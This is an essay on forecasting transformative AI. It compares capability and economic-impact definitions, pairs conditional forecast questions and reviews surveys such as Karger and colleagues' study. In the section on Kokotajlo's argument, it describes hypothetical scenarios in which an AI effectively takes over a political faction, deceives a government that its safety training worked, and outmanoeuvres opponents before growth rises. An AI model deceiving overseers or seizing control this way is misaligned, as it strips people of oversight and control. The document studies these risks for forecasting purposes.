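| 2041 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 10% | Nadella: world growth of 10% |
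| 2042 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 15% | |
| 2043 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% | World growth actually reaches 30% |

Transformative AI arrives in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2041 or 2043, depending on the definition. In 2034, AI could do 80% of the world's paid work for no more than it costs to employ people, yet economic growth is still 3%. It would be badly wrong to conclude from the growth rate that AI couldn't do much.

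Both of AI Impacts' milestones are missing from the table because they require AI to do everything. They never happen in this future, even though world output eventually grows by 30% a year.

The 13-year gap between the first date and the last depends heavily on the third rule. Each extra year that employers wait makes the last three dates a year later and doesn't change the others. If the AI were the same but employers waited 30 years instead of eight, about as long as factory electrification took to go from 10% to 90%, growth would reach 30% in 2065, and the definitions would resolve up to 35 years apart.

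### Futures in which the order changes

Economic impact does not have to follow capability. Suppose instead that AI can do 40% of work in 2028 and never improves. In 2029, an investment boom unrelated to AI raises world growth to 10% for a year. The boom meets Nadella's test 12 years earlier than in the previous scenario, and the other five tests are never met.

If the original rules apply but laws reserve 60% of work for people, AI still develops on schedule, meeting OpenAI's definition in 2030 and Karnofsky's in 2032. But it never does more than 40% of the work, so growth levels off at 5% instead of surging. Whether AI meets Cotra's definition depends on whether banned uses count as profitable.

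In a fourth version, employers hand work over to AI as soon as it can do the work for what a human would cost. AI then does over half of all work in 2032, the same year it meets Karnofsky's test. Economic growth reaches 30% in 2035, when AI meets Cotra's test.

| Definition | Original future | Boom without better AI | Work reserved for people | No delay in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 2030 | Never | 2030 | 2030 |
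| Karnofsky's test about jobs | 2032 | Never | 2032 | 2032 |
| Cotra | 2035 | Never | 2035, if banned uses count | 2035 |
| AI does over half of work | 2040 | Never | Never | 2032 |
| World growth of 10% | 2041 | 2029 | Never | 2033 |
| World growth of 30% | 2043 | Never | Never | 2035 |

Even with no delay, the first and last dates are five years apart, because the definitions set different thresholds. Growth reaches 10% two years before AI meets Cotra's definition, so an impact test with a low threshold can resolve before a conditional test with a high one.

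If one of the definitions is never met, the gap between their dates can't be measured in years. A forecaster who gives only a median gap has to leave those cases out or treat "never" as a very late date. Stating the probability of "never" separately is clearer, much as the Forecasting Research Institute separated whether AGI would arrive by 2100 from when.

### How readers mistake one date for another

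Sarma and colleagues reported AI Impacts' date of 2116 for full automation and wrote that it "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey question explicitly excluded adoption. A reader of that summary would reasonably conclude that researchers expected companies to take about 70 years to put capable machines to work. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their own respondents also took the question to include adoption. Sarma and colleagues do warn that dates differ enormously between definitions.

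Headlines usually have room for only one date. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covered the same survey when it appeared in a journal. The article's opening mentions full automation, but someone who saw only the headline would not know that the survey also gave a date of 2116 for it. "Human-level" also understates machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers were about two years old by then, and AI Impacts already had newer responses that pointed to 2042.

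A shared label can mislead readers even when everyone defines their terms. If one group expects HLMI in 2030 and another expects it in 2042, both could be right, because AI Impacts' definition also requires the machines to do physical work, and to do it cheaply. A reader may still think the two groups disagree by 12 years about the same machines.

Economic forecasts can also be mistaken for answers to claims about AI's abilities or dangers. *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported on a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% of whom expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. The article contrasted this optimism sharply with AI company leaders' warnings that AI agents might behave in unpredictable and destructive ways. But an economist can expect faster growth and still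 think the agents are dangerous. "Significantly" could also mean an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, which would matter a great deal to a finance ministry but is far below Nadella's 10%.

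## Could the decisive events come before growth does?

In his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people could lose control over AI years before economic growth speeds up. If he is right, anyone who waits for faster growth before calling AI transformative may recognize it too late to make it safer. The essay is about the risk of disaster, so it matters much less to someone who wants to know what will happen to wages or taxes.

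### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want to reduce the risk from AI need to know when the "point of no return" will come, which is when they lose most of their ability to reduce it.
2. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of what AI can do.
3. They may require different abilities, and each takes its own time to follow once those abilities exist.
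4. The two could therefore come years apart, in either order, so growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI able to raise growth exists in 2030 but takes eight years to spread, while AI able to take over a government exists in 2033 and needs only one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and fast growth in 2038, even though the abilities behind growth appeared first.

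These premises show only that the dates can differ, and Kokotajlo accepted that the point of no return might also come with faster growth or years after it. When he later reviewed *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first. That claim depends on how plausible his scenarios are and on what counts as faster growth, which he put at 9% a year or more. World growth could double from the 3.1% forecast for 2026 and still fall short of 9%, so rising growth might provide some warning even in his scenarios.

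In one of his scenarios, the first very capable AI costs a million dollars a day to run. At that price it can't replace office workers, so it hardly affects economic output. But a political faction could afford one copy, and that copy might end up effectively running the faction.

An AI that wanted control might only have to stop people from opposing it, for example by persuading a government that its safety training had worked. Kokotajlo thought this could be much easier than speeding up the world economy, because in 2020 the people worried about such an AI were few and easy to ignore.

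He also described a future that would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. A government builds an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, and the AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents. Its cost and the remaining restrictions on it then slow its effect on the economy, so growth rises gradually. Economists would record a slow takeoff that began after people had already lost control.

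### Europe before the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By his account, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, and people elsewhere could do little to change that. World output then still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, but growth didn't really pick up until about 1850.

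One critic replied, citing population figures, that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Population is a rough guide to output in this period because output per person grew very slowly. The figures for Britain and Spain come from the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic estimates, and the world figures are less certain.

| Period | Population growth a year, Britain | Spain | World |
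|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Britain's growth nearly tripled after 1500, which supports the critic. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth will probably speed up in a few countries first. But Spain's growth barely increased, even though Spain had conquered far more of the Americas than Britain had by 1700. To get a warning from the leading country's growth, an observer in 1500 would have needed to know which country to watch.

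The critic also put the European experience in modern terms: American output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, or grow by about 4.7% and then 10.4% a year. Extraordinary events would begin during the second doubling, but observers would be sure of a new era only at the end of it. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had thought, but he still thought a wider gap between growth and the point of no return was plausible. He had already warned against relying heavily on historical analogies.

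Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, strengthened the argument in a comment on the essay. He pointed out that a major new technology can slow growth at first, while companies reorganise around it, so growth might be falling when the point of no return comes. Another reader suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, which could rise as soon as investors expected large profits. Kokotajlo thought this was a significantly better measure than world output, but still not a great one.

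### Why Christiano uses output anyway

Paul Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return when he discussed the essay with Kokotajlo. He treats rapid growth as a sign of AI's other powers, including military ones. Output is an attractive measure because it adds up AI's effects in every industry, so nobody has to guess in advance which ability will matter most. A doubling of world output is also harder to fake than a good benchmark score, which a company can train a model to get.

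Christiano's main reason is that weaker systems should come first and be profitable. Before anyone builds an AI that could double world output in a year, someone will probably build one that could raise it by half, and he expects years to pass between the two. A developer with the weaker system would have a strong reason to sell it. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano also expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put one generation to use before a substantially better one arrived.

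The arithmetic in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a future in which growth would give some warning. In that future, AI can replace people perfectly, and its output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, which nearly doubles the total by itself. If human output also grows by 3% a year, world growth in those four years is about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53%. Growth passes 10% two years before the one-year doubling begins. But this calculation includes only AI in use, so growth can't give any warning of a dangerous system that nobody has put to work in the economy.

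Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects the idea that slightly weaker systems must have only slightly smaller effects. He gives the example of a nuclear reactor, which does very little just below the critical point but starts a growing chain reaction just above it. Similarly, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built no civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

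So far, Christiano has been right about weaker systems. AI companies' sales had grown enormously by late 2026, without any AI catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky fears. But Christiano's argument also requires those sales to lead to rapid economic growth before AI becomes dangerous, and growth in 2026 was ordinary. The sales figures also fit Yudkowsky's view, since he expected AI to make money in lightly regulated businesses.

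In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before a catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely that it would. But Yudkowsky could win only after the catastrophe, when the money would be no use to him.

### Whether regulation would hold growth down

Yudkowsky also expects laws and bureaucracy to keep AI out of much of the economy. A vaccine may take a day to design but far longer to approve, so an AI that designs one in an hour hardly helps. Better house designs don't produce more houses where the law forbids building them. On this view, growth stays low until an AI is powerful enough to get around the rules, and an AI that powerful is also dangerous.

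The economist Eli Dourado has made a related argument that doesn't involve a catastrophe. He compares AI with online video, which became enormously popular but, in his view, contributed little to economic growth. Readers replied that video calls had kept parts of the economy running during the pandemic, and that people now learn from videos how to do repairs they would once have paid for. The repairs benefit people, but they don't show that Dourado is wrong about growth, because GDP leaves out unpaid work at home.

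Regulation would have to cover much of the economy to keep growth ordinary. Suppose, for illustration, that restricted industries grow by 2% a year and all others by 30%. Total growth stays below 10% only if restricted industries make up more than about 71% of the economy. Christiano pointed out that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and he doubted that every country would refuse to build them. Governments may tolerate rules that reduce growth by half a percentage point, but they would find it much harder to keep those rules while a neighbouring country grew by 20% a year.

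The regulatory argument is therefore more convincing for one country over a few years than for the whole world over decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds that growth models often predict explosive growth even when investment is delayed, but it treats regulation as a separate major issue. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth*, thinks that advanced enough AI would probably push world growth above the fastest rates that poorer countries have sustained while catching up with richer ones. He also argues that we can learn little from economic theory alone about how full automation would affect growth. Even if both papers are right about the long run, a five-year delay could matter enormously to someone trying to prevent a disaster.

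One response is to stop using GDP for this purpose. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that if governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, forecasters need other ways to recognise a world full of very capable AI tools. Someone replied by asking which measures would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment records would have, but only if someone had thought to look at typists. Kokotajlo's own substitute is a list of conditions in the period before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn and whether many projects or only a few have advanced AI. The list comes closer than GDP to what he cares about, but he admitted that it has no precise rules for deciding whether the conditions hold, so two forecasters could easily disagree.

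### When the economic change is what matters

For questions about wages, public finance and living standards, the economic change is the outcome that matters. A demonstration that AI can do accounting doesn't reduce any accountant's pay, so the date when AI reaches a capability is useful for these questions only as a warning.

Acting on that warning too early can be expensive. In the invented future with six dates, AI passes Karnofsky's test about jobs in 2032, but world growth doesn't reach 10% until 2041. If a government started borrowing in 2032 to spend an extra 1% of GDP a year, expecting rapid growth to pay for it, it would have added about 9% of a year's GDP to its debt by 2041, before interest.

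Growth can also be the wrong economic test. If output rose by 10% while labour's share of income fell from 53% to 45%, total pay would fall by about 7%. A union or a welfare ministry should therefore follow pay and employment directly, because growth could reach a chosen threshold while most workers were getting poorer.

The right definition depends on the decision it will inform, especially on how long that decision takes to carry out. Tests that AI meets later usually provide firmer evidence but leave less time to act, so it makes sense to use the latest one that still leaves enough. If employers take eight years to adopt AI and a retraining programme takes three years to set up, a government can wait until AI costs less than people before starting the programme. But if a new model could help someone build a weapon in its first week, the government can't wait for any economic figure.

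| Decision | Fitting test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When to require safeguards on a dangerous model | Whether it can do the dangerous task at all, at any price | One expensive copy may be enough |
| When to set up retraining programmes | How much work AI could do for no more than people cost | Employers will probably take years to switch |
| When to pay support to displaced workers | Employment and pay in the affected jobs | People need the money when they lose income |
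| How much tax revenue to expect next year | Growth in output, wages and profits | Receipts depend on these whatever AI can do |
| When to build more power stations | Electricity use and construction plans at data centres | Demand can rise before AI does much useful work |

A clause in a definition of transformative AI can suit one decision and be wrong for another. Requiring AI to cost no more than a person makes sense in a forecast about jobs, because few employers would pay more for a machine. The same requirement would be a serious mistake in a test for AI-designed weapons, because an army might pay a million dollars a day for a system that no accounting firm would buy at that price.

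## How can capability and impact questions be paired?

A forecaster can pair a capability question with an impact question. The first is how likely AI is to be able to do something by a given date. The second is how likely an economic change is within a set period, answered once assuming the capability has arrived and once assuming it hasn't. Comparing the answers shows how much of the forecast depends on the technology and how much on its use in the economy.

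### The arithmetic of a pair

Suppose the capability is doing most freelance computer work as well and as cheaply as people by the end of 2030. The impact is American growth averaging at least 6% a year over three consecutive years between 2031 and 2035. Anna, an invented forecaster, thinks the capability has a 60% chance of arriving on time. She gives fast growth a 10% chance if it does and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance of fast growth is:

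(0.6 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.005) = 0.062, or 6.2%

The 0.5% has to cover both fast growth from other causes and AI that gains the capability a year or two late but still raises growth in time.

Readers might have thought Anna doubted AI would become very capable if they had seen only her 6.2% answer to the impact question, or that she expected a boom if they had seen only her 60% answer to the capability question. Ben, another invented forecaster, also gives fast growth a 6.2% chance, but for nearly the opposite reasons.

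| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the capability by the end of 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of fast growth if it arrives | 10% | 57.5% |
| Chance of fast growth if it doesn't | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall chance of fast growth | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Forecast once the capability has arrived | 10% | 57.5% |
| Forecast after three more years of ordinary growth | 5.3% | 40% |

The last two rows show what should happen if the capability arrives and growth does not. Both forecasts rise at first, because one condition for fast growth is now in place. They then fall as time runs out. Suppose both forecasters had thought that fast growth, if it came at all, was as likely to show up by the end of 2033 as afterwards. If p is the forecast on arrival, the forecast after three ordinary years is:

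0.5p / (1 − 0.5p)

For Anna this is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%. The slow growth gives neither of them a reason to conclude that the AI is less capable than the trial showed.

Pairing also shows who forecast better. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the capability arrives but fast growth never does, Anna and Ben both look excellent on the impact question alone, with scores of 0.004. On the paired questions, Anna scores 0.16 for the capability and 0.01 for growth, while Ben scores 0.81 and 0.33.

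### The largest study of this kind

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to forecast the US economy. About half the AI experts worked at AI companies and the others in policy research. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Everyone gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for three scenarios.

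| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days; robots load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal; cuts years of research to months or days; robots can do the full range of factory work | 14.0% |

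The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as professionals who do the same work and costs no more than their pay. Respondents had to imagine a panel of experts choosing the scenario closest to reality at the end of 2030.

The next table gives each group's median forecasts in the order slow / moderate / rapid. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

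| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, start of 2030 | Participation, start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0 / 2.6 / 3.3% | 2.0 / 2.8 / 3.5% | 61.5 / 60.7 / 59.3% | 59.2 / 57.0 / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3 / 3.0 / 3.7% | 2.6 / 4.0 / 5.3% | 62.0 / 61.1 / 60.0% | 59.7 / 59.0 / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 / 2.6 / 3.7% | 2.2 / 2.6 / 4.0% | 62.1 / 61.0 / 59.0% | 59.1 / 58.0 / 54.6% |
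| General public | 2.0 / 2.7 / 3.5% | 2.2 / 3.0 / 4.5% | 62.0 / 61.7 / 60.2% | 60.0 / 60.0 / 58.0% |

AI in the rapid scenario would arguably meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, yet no group's median growth forecast comes near Nadella's 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would call AI transformative if total factor productivity grew at least three times as fast as its recent rate of about 1%, and no group's median reaches that either. However, about a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid.

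The economists' answers fit together well. Weighting their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by the probabilities of the scenarios gives:

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = about 2.5%

Their median overall forecast was also 2.5%. (Medians need not combine this neatly.)

A reader can use the same calculation to update the forecast without a new survey. By November 2026, AI had helped settle hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so the slow scenario no longer described that field. Ruling out that scenario, while keeping the ratio between the other two probabilities the same, would raise expected growth only to about 2.8%. Even certainty about the rapid scenario would raise it only to 3.3%.

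One reason is that the dates don't match. The first growth period ends at the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so the AI may not exist until the period is over. The next period begins 15 years later. Forecasts for 2031–2035 would have been much more informative about how quickly capable AI affects growth.

The survey also has weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their participation forecast for 2050 from 58% to 55%. The survey displayed past data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to historical rates.

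### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Economists who gave the rapid AI progress scenario an above-median probability did not expect higher growth in it up to 2030 than other economists did. They forecast 3.3%, while the others forecast 3.5%. For 2045–2049 they forecast the higher growth, 4.0% compared with 3.3%, although the two groups' forecasts overlapped considerably. Economists disagreed more sharply about the effects of rapid progress. About 23% expected growth of at least 5% up to 2030 in the rapid scenario, and this group expected labor force participation to fall to 46.6% by 2050, compared with 58% among the rest.

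Karger and colleagues measured this by combining the economists' forecasts into one distribution and dividing its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. These are the results for growth up to 2030:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
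| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement among economists accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that disagreement is about AI's effects. Almost all of the 5.2% of variance linked to AI's capabilities comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) incorrectly attributes that 5.2% to disagreement.

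The finding contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. But two people may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and the method would count that as disagreement about effects. The method also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, which probably makes little difference for growth up to 2030 because the economists' medians for the two are only 0.6 points apart.

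More importantly, the result depends on who answered. If most people think that even rapid AI progress would add only about a percentage point to growth, disagreement about AI progress can't change their growth forecasts much. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 8% and 6% if AI progress is rapid and about 2% otherwise. One thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance and the other 10%. Here, differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the spread. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to cause explosive growth, few of whom took part in this survey.

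### Other forecasts that track both sides

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the median AGI date of 2050, is a three-year monthly survey of specialists. In February 2026 it included a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' questions. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the main study's figure, but the median growth forecast up to 2030 was still 2.5%. The higher probability need not change the growth forecast much, because by the main study's medians, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds only 0.13 percentage points to expected growth.

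Computer scientists on the panel expected growth of 5.0% up to 2030 if progress was rapid, while economists expected 3.0%. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. LEAP could test this by asking the same people the same questions again.

It is too early to score the main forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy over time, according to its summary of the study. Karger and colleagues also asked some short-term questions that can be checked sooner. These covered unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth and productivity over the year to the fourth quarter, and the highest annual recurring revenue of any AI-focused company at the end of December.

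AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs yearly surveys that cover both benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. For 2025, the benchmark forecasts were about right but the revenue forecasts were too low, which suggests that forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI of roughly the ability they expected. Benchmark questions alone would not have revealed this error. The forecasts are separate rather than conditional, but they have the advantage of resolving within a year.

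Metaculus's two questions on general AI, with central dates of 2028 and 2032, are both capability questions, so a reader interested in the economic gap would need to add a question about growth. It would be a mistake to subtract one median date from the other. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| | Capability | Fast growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2028 | 2035 | 7 years |
| Future B | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
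| Future C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2030 and 2041, 11 years apart, but the median gap is seven years. Forecasters should therefore estimate the gap directly and give a separate probability for "never".

### A model pair

The two questions below are the full versions of the ones Anna and Ben answered. The question writer names five judges in advance, three economists and two AI researchers, with a replacement for each.

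**Capability question**

> Will an AI system pass this trial by 31 December 2030? A tester with no financial ties to the developer randomly selects 400 projects that can be done on a computer from those clients paid for on large freelance websites in the previous 12 months. The system gets the brief and files the freelancer had, but no human help with the work. It passes if professionals in each field, who do not know who did the work, judge at least 80% of its projects to be as good as the freelancer's or better. Its cost per accepted project, including failed attempts and human checking, must also be no higher than the average price clients paid. If nobody has run the trial by the deadline, the judges decide by majority whether any system available by then would have passed.

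**Impact question**

> Will American real GDP grow by an average of at least 6% a year over any three consecutive calendar years from 2031 to 2035? If GDP fell before the three years began, the average is measured from the previous peak. The judges will use the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual estimates as of 1 November 2036, or the International Monetary Fund's if the Bureau no longer publishes them. If neither exists, the judges will make their own estimate by the end of 2037. For the answer to be yes, a majority of the judges must also find that growth would probably have averaged less than 6% if companies had built the same data centres but nobody had used AI for work.

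Forecasters give the chance of a yes to the capability question, then the chance of a yes to the impact question in each case.

| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Reliability: 80% of randomly drawn projects | A developer passing with a few successes it picked itself |
| Cost, including failures and checking | A yes for a system that costs more than the people it would replace |
| Growth period that starts in 2031 | Counting growth from before the capability deadline |
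| Named data source and revision date | Two defensible answers, as with the 3.4% and 4.3% estimates for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Three-year average, measured from the last peak | A yes because of one unusual year or a recovery from recession |
| Attribution to the use of AI | A yes because of an oil discovery or a construction boom |
| Fallback judges | No ruling because nobody ran the trial or the statistics ended |

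The last clause is useful because, among the people in Karger and colleagues' survey who expected the fastest growth, some thought the United States might no longer exist, and others wondered whether its GDP would include economic activity in space. The survey's instructions were to enter −100% if human economic activity had ceased.

The 6% threshold is close to the lowest output growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition would imply in an economy like today's. A 30% threshold would be closer to Cotra's definition, but if nearly everyone put the chance of reaching it near zero, it would be hard to tell from their answers how their views differed. A question writer could ask about both thresholds.

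The attribution clause is the weakest part of the pair because it depends on the judges' opinion of how the economy would have done without AI. The impact question is therefore worth asking a second time without the clause. The judges' opinion hardly matters if a forecaster says 10% with the clause and 11% without it, but it matters a great deal if the answers are 10% and 25%.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

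Anna thinks fast growth is 20 times as likely if the capability arrives. It doesn't follow that the capability would make it 20 times as likely, because something else may affect both. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war that would prevent both the capability and fast growth. In peacetime, the capability has a 75% chance and fast growth has an 8% chance, and neither affects the other. Then:

- The capability has a 60% chance overall (0.8 × 0.75).
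- If it arrives, there was no war, so fast growth has an 8% chance.
- If it doesn't arrive, there is an even chance that war was the reason, so fast growth has only a 4% chance.

The capability doubles the chance of fast growth in the forecast, although it has no effect on growth at all.

The economists' forecast for participation in 2050 is 4.2 points lower in the rapid AI progress scenario than in the slow one, which is about 11 million people at today's adult population. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million when they estimate how many jobs rapid progress would eliminate, and they warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too.

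The distinction matters most for policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions about how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, so that forecasts help people decide what to do. But a government might restrict AI because it was advancing quickly. Forecasters could then correctly associate restrictions with faster progress even if the restrictions slowed it down. Karger and colleagues reduce this problem in their policy questions by telling people to estimate the effect of each policy in isolation, regardless of the political conditions that might lead to it.

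### Long waits and the questions in between

Long-range forecasters have little to gain from being right. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations rather than for accuracy. This was reasonable, since a prize for accuracy about 2050 would be worth little to most people now. At an interest rate of 5%, $500 paid in 24 years is worth about $155 today.

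Conditional questions make the problem worse because nobody can score a forecast whose condition never comes true. If the economists' 14% is right, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to score their forecasts for the rapid scenario. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Questions about the steps between capability and growth give earlier answers. Suppose Anna thinks that if the capability arrives, there is an even chance that AI will assist with a third of American working hours by the end of 2032. She gives fast growth a 19% chance if that happens and 1% if it doesn't, which produces her original forecast:

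(0.5 × 0.19) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.10, or 10%

At the end of 2032, three years before the growth period ends, her forecast should move to 19% or 1%. Prices, AI revenue and productivity in the industries that use AI most could serve as other steps.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists what share of working hours generative AI would assist with in 2030. The median answer was 10.1% overall, and 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. By one estimate, which may not be fully comparable, the share was already 5.7% in mid-2025. If it kept rising at the pace of the previous months, it would pass 10.1% by about 2027, so this forecast could prove too low long before anyone can judge the growth forecasts.

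The answer would also help to explain slow growth. If AI became very capable but assisted with only 8% of working hours in 2030, low adoption would be the likely cause. If it assisted with 24% and growth was still ordinary, low adoption would be a poor explanation. Economists would need to find out whether AI saved less time than people thought, whether slower tasks held back output, or whether the gains were missing from the statistics.
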